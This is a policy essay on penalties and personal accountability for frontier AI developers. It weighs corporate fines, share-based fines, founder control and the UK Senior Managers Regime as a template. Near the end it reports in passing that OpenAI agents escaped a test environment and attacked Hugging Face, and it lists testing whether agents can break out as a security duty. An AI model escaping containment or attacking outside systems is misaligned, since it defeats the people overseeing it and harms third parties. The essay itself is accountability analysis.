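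Courts may order a company to pay less than it can afford. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they find full liability unfair or socially undesirable. The paper recommends rules that require precautions in advance. A penalty for breaking such a rule only has to exceed the profit from breaking it, and a large developer can usually pay that much.

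Friedman would instead charge the unpaid part of the bill to the other frontier developers, according to how risky each one was, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. This would give rivals a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. Normally they would pay only once the company at fault had run out of money, so that no company could save itself by leaving the cost to others. It is odd to make shareholders of a careful company pay for a careless one, but Friedman argues that otherwise the victims would pay. He acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts holding developers liable. It is also doubtful that the whole industry could pay $16 trillion.

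Personal sanctions also have a maximum, so an executive could face the same twenty years in prison whether the disaster cost $20 billion or $16 trillion. Unlike a fine on the company, though, prison remains a threat even if the company goes bankrupt.

### Fines paid in shares

Coffee proposed equity fines as his answer to the deterrence trap. Instead of paying cash, a convicted company would issue new shares to a state fund for victims of crime. The shares would be worth as much as the cash fine needed to deter the offence, and the fund could sell them when it liked.

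If the skipped test led to a $20 billion cyberattack, the fine could be $200 billion. Paying it in cash would use up most of Anthropic's money, even after its share sale, and the company has $70 billion of spending due within a year. If Anthropic paid in shares instead, it would issue enough new stock to make up 10% of the enlarged total. Every existing shareholder's part of the company would shrink by a tenth, and the chief executive's $28 billion stake would lose about $2.8 billion. The company would keep its cash and could go on paying its staff and suppliers.

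Existing shareholders lose $200 billion whether the company pays the fine in cash or in shares. The equity fine protects the other people Coffee worried about: workers, lenders and customers. It also allows larger fines, since a company's shares are usually worth far more than its spare cash.

Coffee hoped that a fine paid in new shares would also frighten managers, because an outsider could buy a large block of shares from a willing seller to help take over the company and replace them. Managers have no reason to fear this where founders keep control of the votes no matter how many shares the company issues.

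If an AI system causes a disaster, the developer's share price will probably collapse before any court reaches a verdict, so a fine paid in shares would give the state a large part of a company worth little. A state that kept its shares would also profit from the success of a company it was supposed to regulate. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 provides for such fines.

### What economists assume when they recommend fining the company

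Becker preferred fines to prison wherever the offender could pay. A fine moves money from one party to another, while prison takes away the offender's freedom and makes the public pay for guards and buildings, and nobody receives anything in return. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, treat the choice between fines, prison and a mixture as one of the field's basic questions.

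Companies can generally pay more than people can, so Becker's reasoning seems to support large corporate fines and few prison sentences. But this assumes that owners who fear a fine will supervise employees closely enough and punish the right ones. Arlen and Kraakman explain why they might not, and hypothetical figures illustrate how large the problem can be.

Suppose a developer has no internal checks. Each year there is a 20% chance that somebody skips a required test, and a 10% chance that the regulator finds out if they do. With a fine of $1 billion, the expected penalty is $20 million a year. Internal checks would halve the chance of a skipped test, but they would also leave records that raise the chance of discovery to 60%. The expected penalty would then triple to $60 million a year, even though the company would be safer.

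If the regulator charges only $200 million when a company has checked for its own violations and reported them, the expected penalty for a company that checks falls to $12 million. Checking then saves money as long as it costs less than $8 million a year. The full $1 billion still has to apply to companies that don't check, or they would have no reason to start.

The company in Polinsky and Shavell's model already wants careful employees, but it can see only whether an accident happens, not how careful each employee is. It therefore has to reward and punish by results. For an employee to have the right incentive, pay after an accident would have to be lower than pay after a safe year by the full amount of the harm. In their example, an employee who earns about $32,000 would have to risk losing $500,000.

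The state can get closer to that figure than an employer can. People who face jail for not paying a fine will use up their savings and borrow from relatives, whereas an employer who wins a lawsuit still has to find the employee's assets. Dismissal also isn't much of a threat to an AI researcher, who could probably start at a rival within weeks.

The two economists also recommend different rules for the company and the employee. The company should pay for every accident, so that its prices reflect the harm, but the employee should pay only after failing to take proper care. A limited penalty then gives the employee a stronger reason to take care, because doing so avoids the penalty completely. In their example, a fine of about $26,000 is enough to make care worthwhile, compared with $34,000 if employees had to pay after every accident. Under these rules, a frontier developer's chief executive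 who ran the test would owe nothing if the model did harm anyway, but the company would still pay.

Their argument fits an engineer better than a founder. A founder with billions of dollars has plenty to lose, so a lack of money doesn't limit the company's power to punish them. The model also doesn't account for a person who sets the company's goals and whom nobody inside it will punish.

### Losses beyond the fine

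The best argument for penalising companies is that they may lose more from the damage to their reputation than from the fine. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied US companies that regulators had caught misstating their accounts, and estimated that reputational damage cost them more than seven times as much as all their legal penalties together. Customers, lenders and investors who learn that a company has lied to them demand better terms or go elsewhere. Prosecuting one manager might not have this effect, since the company can present the manager as an exception.

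Anthropic looks vulnerable to such losses. It warned in its draft prospectus that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop spending at any time. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. If a finding of concealed safety failures had driven both away that year, the company would have lost about $1.1 billion in annual revenue, eight times the $138 million maximum fine.

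However, misstated accounts harm people who do business with the company and can retaliate. A hospital attacked by a model it never bought has no contract to cancel. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied companies that broke environmental laws, where the victims are often strangers, and found that their losses in market value were about as large as the legal penalties, with little sign of an extra loss from reputation. A skipped safety test could endanger customers or outsiders. Customers may leave if they fear that the model will damage their own systems, but they have less reason to leave if only outsiders are at risk, and then the fine has to provide nearly all the deterrence.

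A company's share price can also rise when it acts cautiously. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At a company value of $2 trillion, that rise would be worth about $140 billion, or 70 times a $2 billion fine, and the chief executive's stake would have gained about $2 billion.

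One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors like safety, because the same announcement proposed rules that would slow down Anthropic's rivals, and the shares had been on sale for less than two weeks. The size of the price movement is more informative than its direction. If an early release raised the share price by just 1%, the chief executive would gain about $280 million on paper, nearly ten times the $29 million he or she would lose from a $2 billion fine.

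## Founder control and unusual ownership at AI companies

Investors bear most of a fine on an AI company, but they don't decide whether to run a safety test. For the fine to change that decision, investors have to pressure the people who make it.

In an ordinary listed company, shareholders can press the board to replace a chief executive whose decisions lead to a fine. Suppose a regulator fines a developer $1.4 billion for skipping a required test. The share price falls, and large shareholders such as pension funds complain to the directors. If nothing changes, they vote against those directors at the next annual meeting, and some sue to make the directors repay the company. Directors who want to keep their seats dismiss the chief executive, and the successor runs the test.

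Most of the largest AI developers have removed at least one of these steps. Some have dual-class shares, which give founders extra votes. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a separate body chooses most or all of the directors.

| Company | Who holds power | Votes or board seats | Ownership | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | More than 61% of votes | Under 15% | A board he can replace |
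| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, founders | 52% of votes | Under 11% | A board they can replace |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive | 85.1% of votes before its June 2026 listing | 42% | Musk |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Appoints and removes the directors | About 26% in October 2025 | A board the foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of seven directors | None | A board with a trust-appointed majority |
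| | Seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, which decide the other three seats | About 10% before its listing | |

The voting figures for Meta and Alphabet come from two shareholder proposals to abolish the extra votes, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. PRI is an investor network backed by the United Nations.

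Founders hold voting control of both Alphabet and Meta, but Alphabet's founders no longer run the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could replace its hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over a fine. Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder, so other shareholders could not replace him without his consent.

Musk has more protection than Zuckerberg. He owns 93.6% of SpaceX's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, investingLive (2026) reported. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he can't be removed without his own vote, as pension fund managers pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common" because boards can usually dismiss a chief executive.

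OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. Anthropic's trust is meant to add that accountability. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, and they can remove the directors they elect. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They couldn't order the company to run a test, for example, though the directors they elect could.

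The trust can lose its board majority if one of its seats is vacant. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was empty, which left three trust-appointed directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, as the pseudonymous writer loops explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026).

### How much a vote against the board achieves

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote lost heavily, with 26.5% support, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of the votes, which leaves less than 39% for everyone else, so more than two-thirds of the other votes must have gone to the proposal.

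Founder control does not explain every defeat of a shareholder proposal. A proposal on child safety and executive pay got 3.4% of all votes, or about a tenth of the outside vote. One on overseeing Meta's use of data for AI got 10.2%, or about a quarter of the outside vote. Both would have failed even if each share had carried one vote. These results give little reason to think outside investors would punish a safety shortcut if they had control, though shareholders sometimes reject a proposal because of its wording.

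Many investors also accept weak voting rights when they buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

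A falling share price can still hurt a company that needs to sell more shares, but after its November listing, Anthropic won't need to sell more for some time. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but that their shares carry no general vote.

### Meta's $5 billion fine

Facebook, now Meta, provides the best test of whether a huge fine affects a company's founder. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that Facebook had broken a 2012 agreement to get users' permission before sharing their data. In July 2019 it fined the company $5 billion, about 9% of the previous year's revenue and three times the proportion that the EU's AI Act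 allows.

Facebook warned in April that it expected to pay an FTC fine of between $3 billion and $5 billion, and its shares rose about 6% the next day, helped by strong results. They rose almost 2% on 12 July, when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved a fine of about $5 billion. These gains don't rule out a cost to shareholders. By July they had expected the fine for months, and many were probably relieved that the FTC hadn't restricted the company's business more severely. But with the share price rising, they had little reason to demand a new chief executive, and they lacked the votes to get one anyway.

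The settlement also required Zuckerberg to certify regularly that the company was following its new privacy programme, and he could personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it did not hold him accountable for what had already happened.

Meta's shareholders then tried to get the money back from the people in charge, seeking at least $7 billion in a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money they win goes to the company. They claimed that directors had failed to stop repeated privacy violations and had agreed to overpay the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

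Shareholders rarely succeed with claims of this kind, which lawyers call Caremark claims after a 1996 Delaware case. They must show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring warnings. In the skipped-test case, the directors who believed the slide would probably win, but the chief executive, who had read the head of safety's email, would be at greater risk of losing.

The Meta case was the first Caremark claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to take the stand. The directors agreed to a $190 million payment, and the court had approved the settlement by April 2026, almost seven years after the fine.

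The directors' liability insurance paid the settlement, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the money plus $4.8 million in expenses. If they got the full amount, Meta would keep about $128 million, less than 3% of the fine. Yet the California teachers' pension fund, one of the shareholders that sued, called the settlement the second-largest of a derivative case in Delaware's history.

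Zuckerberg may have worried more about testifying than about the money. Shareholders at other companies may not be able to bring a founder that close to testifying. The bylaws of SpaceX, a Texas corporation, send most lawsuits to arbitration or to a Texas business court that opened in 2024. In TechCrunch's *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*, the law professor Ann Lipton predicted that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit."

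### The five days when OpenAI fired its chief executive

In November 2023, a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI. Investors had no votes, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. On 17 November, four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the board, under pressure from staff and investors, agreed to take Altman back four days after dismissing him, and that most of the directors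 who had removed him left.

Accounts differ on how far Altman's dismissal was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. It also found that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct didn't require it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors were in much the same position as the board that saw the false slide.

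Altman had told a Senate committee that May that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so a fall in its value would have cost him little directly. Employees and investors had much more to lose, and most of them evidently thought the company was worth more with him in charge. Although investors had no votes, they used their considerable influence to bring him back. If a regulator fines a company and expects its investors to discipline the chief executive, they may prefer to keep one who makes them money.

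Anthropic's trust could have the same problem. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so staff who supported a dismissed chief executive might not need to threaten to leave.

Investors can also gain influence through contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google has since paid part of its commitment by buying shares. Zinner notes that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. But a revenue target gives a company a reason to release a model early. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed target.

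### Why a founder or a trust might be stricter than investors

A fine on a company reduces the wealth of a founder with a large stake, so it puts pressure on the founder even if other shareholders don't. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Facebook in 2019, so his share of the company's $5 billion fine that year was roughly $650 million, which is more than most regulators would fine an individual.

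The larger a chief executive's stake, the smaller the fine a regulator needs to deter them. In the skipped-test case, only a fine of about $7.5 billion would deter a chief executive who owned 1.4% of the shares and valued being first at $10 million. If the same executive owned 42%, as Musk does, about $640 million would be enough.

That is still slightly more than the EU could probably impose. SpaceX's 2025 revenue was $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and 3% of it is $560 million, assuming the Commission counts the whole group. A founder may also care far more about winning than a hired manager does. If being first were worth $1 billion to someone with a 42% stake, the fine would have to reach about $24 billion.

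Meta's directors were accused of overpaying to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The case settled, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. If it was true, every extra billion dollars cost Zuckerberg about $130 million through his shares, and he or the board must have thought personal liability would be worse than that.

Voting control can also protect a cautious founder from impatient investors. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders, in a letter to investors, reserved the option to move more slowly for safety, even at a competitive disadvantage. They gave the example of a model they had held back because of its hacking abilities. Shareholders couldn't vote down such a delay, or an early release.

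Anthropic's trustees don't profit when an early model release raises the share price, so they have less reason than investors to excuse it. They also lose no money when the company is fined. A fine can influence them only as evidence that management did something wrong, and a $1 million penalty with a detailed public finding might provide that evidence as well as a $1 billion penalty without one.

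The OpenAI Foundation is in a different position because its stake would give it about $10 million of a $40 million gain from skipping the test. Its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are supposed to keep that money from influencing decisions. In safety and security decisions, directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' interests, and the foundation can halt a model's release, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring.

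Those powers are stronger than the ones ordinary shareholders have, but the foundation has to be willing to use them. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise, and Altman was on both boards. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

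SpaceX has no trust or foundation that could overrule Musk. A law could penalise him directly, but even if an order removed him from office, he would still have the votes to choose his successor.

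## How the UK Senior Managers Regime assigns and enforces personal responsibility

A regulator must approve the people who run a British bank and its main departments, so the bank's owner has less freedom to choose who is in charge than Musk has at SpaceX. The bank must also put in writing what each of these managers is responsible for, so the regulator knows whom to pursue if something goes wrong.

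The UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime, or Senior Managers Regime for short, has applied to banks since 2016 and was extended in stages to most other financial firms by 2019. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote in 2026 that only a handful of jurisdictions have a standalone system of this type and none has copied the British one in full.

### Nobody in charge of the failure

HBOS, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, needed a rescue in 2008. Four years later, the financial regulator imposed a £500,000 fine and an industry ban on Peter Cummings, who had run HBOS's corporate lending. It penalised no other HBOS executive for the collapse.

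A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by saying they didn't know what was happening, or that a committee had made the decision. Regulators had approved many of these bankers in advance under an older system, but the approvals did not record clearly who was in charge of what. After a failure, investigators had to work that out from organisation charts and minutes, and each executive could blame a colleague.

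Parliament passed the replacement in December 2013. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that legislators wrote detailed requirements into the statute because confidence in financial regulators was low. The government is now removing many of those details.

### From job title to liability

Two regulators run the system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound.

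The regime designates certain roles as senior management functions, such as chief executive, finance director, chief risk officer and head of technology. Another category covers anyone else with overall responsibility for part of the business, so a bank can't keep a powerful manager outside the rules by inventing a new title.

The bank first checks whether its candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and collects references and criminal records. The regulator then makes its own assessment and can refuse approval. If a senior manager leaves suddenly, someone else can fill in without approval, but the bank must apply for it within 12 weeks.

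Each application includes a statement of responsibilities, which describes what the candidate will be in charge of. The regulators also list responsibilities that every firm of a given type must assign to a senior manager. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) says the most important consideration is whether the person is the most senior employee or officer managing that area. A bank therefore shouldn't make a junior manager answerable for something the chief executive decides.

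Banks and the largest non-bank firms must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how all the statements fit together and who reports to whom. A regulator can use the map to spot a task that nobody is responsible for before it causes problems.

Conduct rules require most employees to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and be open with regulators. Senior managers have additional duties, such as taking reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business follows the rules, and disclosing anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

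Some employees below the senior managers have jobs that could significantly harm the firm or its customers. Their employer certifies each year that they are fit for the job, and they don't need the regulator's approval. This yearly check is the "certification" in the regime's full name.

### The duty of responsibility

The most ambitious part of the regime lets a regulator penalise a senior manager because the firm broke a rule. Under this duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove that:

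- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the person was a senior manager there at the time;
- they were responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

The statement of responsibilities helps establish the third point. Most arguments would be about the fourth. Under its guidance, the FCA compares what the manager did with what a competent manager in the same job would have done with the information available at the time. A manager who took sensible precautions isn't liable just because those precautions failed.

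The 2013 law put the burden of proof on the manager, who would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that provision before regulators used it. Regulators must now prove their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not to be true.

Suppose a technology chief says they asked a deputy whether a new system had passed its tests and the deputy said yes. Nobody wrote the conversation down, and the deputy doesn't remember it. The technology chief would probably lose under the original rule, because they have no evidence. Under the current rule the regulator may lose instead, so managers have less reason to keep records, and those who are careless have more reason to avoid them.

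### Fines, bans and a crime without a conviction

The law sets no maximum fine for an individual. The FCA normally starts with a percentage of what the person earned from the job during the breach, up to 40% in the most serious cases. It can then raise the figure for deterrence, and it takes off up to 30% for early settlement. A proposal to revise the deterrence step was out for consultation in 2026, according to *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

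Regulators can also criticise a manager publicly, suspend their approval or restrict what they may do. If the person isn't fit to work in finance, regulators can issue a prohibition order banning them from some or all jobs in the industry, with no fixed end date. This order is separate from director disqualification, which stops someone from running companies in general.

Senior managers can be imprisoned only under a separate criminal offence, which the 2013 law created for decisions that cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors must show that the decision caused the failure and that the manager took it, agreed to it or failed to prevent it. They must also show that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail, and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The maximum sentence is seven years.

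Nobody has been convicted of the offence. Few British banks have failed since 2016, so prosecutors have had little opportunity to use it. It would also be hard to prove, because a large bank usually fails for several reasons at once, and the defence can blame the economy, the other directors or customers who panicked.

### The cases

Using figures from a freedom of information request, Sheen reported in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime since 2016, only one of which had led to a successful enforcement action. In 2026, HSF Kramer wrote that there had been no cases under the duty of responsibility and, at least in the public's perception, no noticeable rise in action against individuals.

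Regulators have used the conduct rules instead. These are five of the best-known cases:

| Manager | Year | What the regulator objected to | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, Barclays | 2018 | Trying to identify a whistleblower | £642,430 |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB | 2023 | Poor oversight of a technology supplier | £81,620 |
| Kristo Käärmann, Wise | 2024 | Not telling the FCA about a tax penalty | £350,000 |
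| Jes Staley, Barclays | 2025 | A misleading letter about Jeffrey Epstein | £1.1 million |
| Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor, BancTrust | 2026 | Not reporting foreign investigations | £99,600 (under challenge) |

In 2016, the Barclays board received anonymous letters criticising a banker whom the chief executive, Jes Staley, had recruited. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written one of them. The regulators decided that he had an obvious conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the matter. In May 2018 they fined him for breaking the rule on due skill, care and diligence. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, but he remained chief executive for another three years.

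Staley's second case concerned his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2019 Barclays assured the FCA in a letter that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank. Staley had not written the letter, but he approved it knowing it was misleading. The FCA found that he had broken the rules on integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure by senior managers. It wanted to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but reduced the fine to £1.1 million, bringing the total for his two fines to about £1.75 million.

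Carlos Abarca's case is much closer to a skipped AI test. He was the chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer system over one weekend in April 2018. The system didn't work properly, many people couldn't reach their money, and the bank didn't return to normal until December.

TSB had outsourced the work to a sister company, which depended on many subcontractors. Before the move, the supplier assured TSB that it was ready. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure that TSB checked those assurances properly or kept reassessing whether the supplier could do the job. It concluded that he had therefore failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that his part of the business followed the rules. He paid a fine of £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling.

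The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, almost 600 times Abarca's fine. They penalised him nearly five years after the bank's failed IT migration, and he was the only individual they fined over it.

His case also complicates HSF Kramer's point about the unused duty of responsibility. A regulator can bring almost the same case under the conduct rule on reasonable steps, without first proving that the firm broke a requirement. There may therefore be no cases under the duty because lawyers chose the easier route, but that would not explain why so few managers have been penalised under either rule.

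The other four cases in the table are about whistleblowing or honesty with regulators, and Simmons & Simmons also see openness as a theme in recent enforcement. Such cases are easier to investigate than poor supervision, because the regulator knows what it was told and only has to find out what was true. To show that a manager supervised a complicated project badly, it must reconstruct years of decisions and then persuade a tribunal that a competent person would have acted differently.

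### Prevention or an empty threat

One of 34 investigations led to a sanction, so a manager already under investigation in those years had about a 3% chance of being sanctioned. Multiplying that chance by Staley's first fine gives an expected penalty of about £19,000, roughly two days' pay for the chief executive of a large British bank. The true figure was higher, because some investigations were still open and an investigation can damage a career whatever its result. Even so, the prospect of a fine probably deterred few bankers from misconduct.

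Supporters reply that a good preventive system should produce few cases. A candidate with a doubtful record may never apply, or may withdraw when the regulator questions them, and neither shows up in enforcement figures. Managers who know exactly what they are responsible for may also ask more questions before something goes wrong.

The PRA published an evaluation of the regime in December 2020, for which it surveyed firms it regulates and sought the views of senior managers. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved.

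That number is weak evidence. The firms were answering their own supervisor about its rules, and an executive has nothing to gain by replying that personal accountability made no difference. The survey also measured opinions, not mistakes or losses. Even if behaviour did improve, banks had just faced a financial crisis, large fines and new rules on bonuses, any of which could have caused the improvement.

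The industry's lobbying is somewhat better evidence, because firms had a reason to complain. When the Treasury asked how to reform the regime, most of the 58 respondents wanted less paperwork, and several said that the annual certificate for less senior staff had become a formality. Respondents to an earlier FCA review broadly agreed that the regime as a whole was effective. If naming responsible managers were a burden with no benefit, more firms would presumably have said so.

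They might also be happy to keep a rule that rarely hurts anyone. But some people evidently take the threat seriously, because several firms told the Treasury that it deters international candidates, particularly from the United States.

The regime has probably made banks clearer about who does what and so prevented some mistakes. There is much less reason to think it deters a senior manager who understands a risk and wants to take it anyway. Abarca failed to check adequately, which clearer responsibilities could plausibly prevent. Staley already had clear responsibilities and had already been fined when he approved the misleading letter about Epstein. To deter someone like him, a regulator would need to win cases more often and sooner.

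### What the 2026 reforms leave in place

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. They began in April 2026 with changes that did not need a new law. Firms now have up to six months to send regulators an updated statement of responsibilities, and they no longer need criminal record checks for a senior manager who moves to another job in the same group.

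Bigger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May. According to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026), it had not yet become law. It would:

- remove the certification system from the statute and let regulators decide what should replace it;
- allow firms to fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval;
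- leave it to regulators to decide when firms need statements of responsibilities and what goes in them;
- end the statutory duties to report breaches of the conduct rules and to train staff in them.

The regulators published their plans for using these powers on 22 October. They propose to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA thinks would save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Firms would still have to check that these people are suitable. The FCA expects to settle the rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force in the second half.

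The proposals would mostly preserve senior managers' personal accountability. Managers whose appointments a firm only has to report to a regulator would be subject to the same conduct rules and duty of responsibility as those whom a regulator approves. The proposals also don't abolish fines or prohibition orders.

The reforms would weaken prevention more than punishment. The FCA acknowledges that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could get through if companies do the vetting. Approval is one of the regime's main preventive tools, so weakening it would make it harder to defend the low number of cases by saying that the regime works through prevention.

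Statements of responsibilities also matter for punishment, because if regulators allow them to become vague, it will be harder to prove that a particular manager was in charge of the activity that went wrong. For now, firms must keep a full record of changes to these statements, even when they report the changes late.

### A Senior Managers Regime for AI developers

No frontier AI developer has to name the person responsible for testing a model, at least not in a way that makes that person liable. A law modelled on the British regime could designate five functions:

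| Function | What its holder would answer for | What reasonable steps might include |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Starting, pausing and stopping the training of a new model | Testing for dangerous abilities during training, with results that trigger a pause agreed in advance |
| Internal deployment | Use of unreleased models inside the company | Limiting which systems AI agents can reach, and keeping logs that somebody reads |
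| Release | Offering a model to customers | Making release impossible until every required test result is on file |
| Security | Protecting models and test environments | Paying outsiders to try to break in, and testing whether agents can get out |
| Incident reporting | Telling regulators about accidents on time | Giving staff a way to report that bypasses the managers involved |

Internal deployment needs its own function because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. If the company had made one person responsible for internal deployment, investigators would at least have known whose precautions to examine.

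In the hypothetical skipped-test case, the chief executive would almost certainly hold the release function, since they made the decision. A regulator would first have to show that the company broke a rule. In California, that rule might come from the company's own published safety framework, if the company had promised the test there. The regulator would then have to consider whether the chief executive took reasonable steps to prevent the breach, which would be hard to argue given that they approved the release after reading the head of safety's email.

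The regime would add more in the harder version of the case, in which the chief executive says only that the release date cannot slip and a manager two levels down quietly drops the test. A criminal court would look for evidence that the chief executive knew. Under the duty of responsibility, it could be enough to show that a competent person in charge of releases would have had a system for noticing a missing test. The chief executive would have a good defence if such a system existed and the manager had forged the results, but a poor one after pressing everyone to hurry and never asking whether the tests were finished.

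The directors who saw the slide would be in a similar position to TSB, which accepted assurances that a supplier was ready. One of them, perhaps the chair of a safety committee, could have a personal duty to look at the underlying results.

The head of safety has already objected, but might also have to tell the regulator if the chief executive went ahead anyway. A company might give the head of safety the release function on paper while the chief executive keeps the real power. The FCA prefers a function to be held by the most senior person managing that area, which would prevent this if an AI regulator adopted the same preference and checked that companies followed it.

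A list of executive posts would miss founders who hold no executive job, such as Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Alphabet. The PRA recently extended one of its senior management functions to "controllers", meaning people with a large stake in or influence over a firm. HSF Kramer call this a potential misstep because it mixes rules about owners with rules about managers. But mixing them might be sensible at an AI company where the owner can overrule every manager.

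### What banks have that AI companies lack

Applying this regime to AI developers would require an authority to approve their senior managers. Neither the European Commission nor California's attorney general has that power, and an authority that did would need staff who could judge candidates' competence. Approval would also take time. The FCA decided 94.7% of applications within two months in a recent quarter. Two months is quick for a bank but longer than the three weeks that the chief executive in the hypothetical case was trying to save. Letting someone fill the role temporarily, as banks can, would avoid most of the delay.

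Banking also has decades of rules on capital, outsourcing and computer systems, from which a tribunal can work out roughly what a competent manager does. AI developers' published safety frameworks differ between companies and change as the models do. If three of four large developers skip a test under competitive pressure, the fourth can argue that a reasonable person in the industry would skip it. A regulator could address this by specifying the test, or by using the outside assessors that California plans to designate by 2028.

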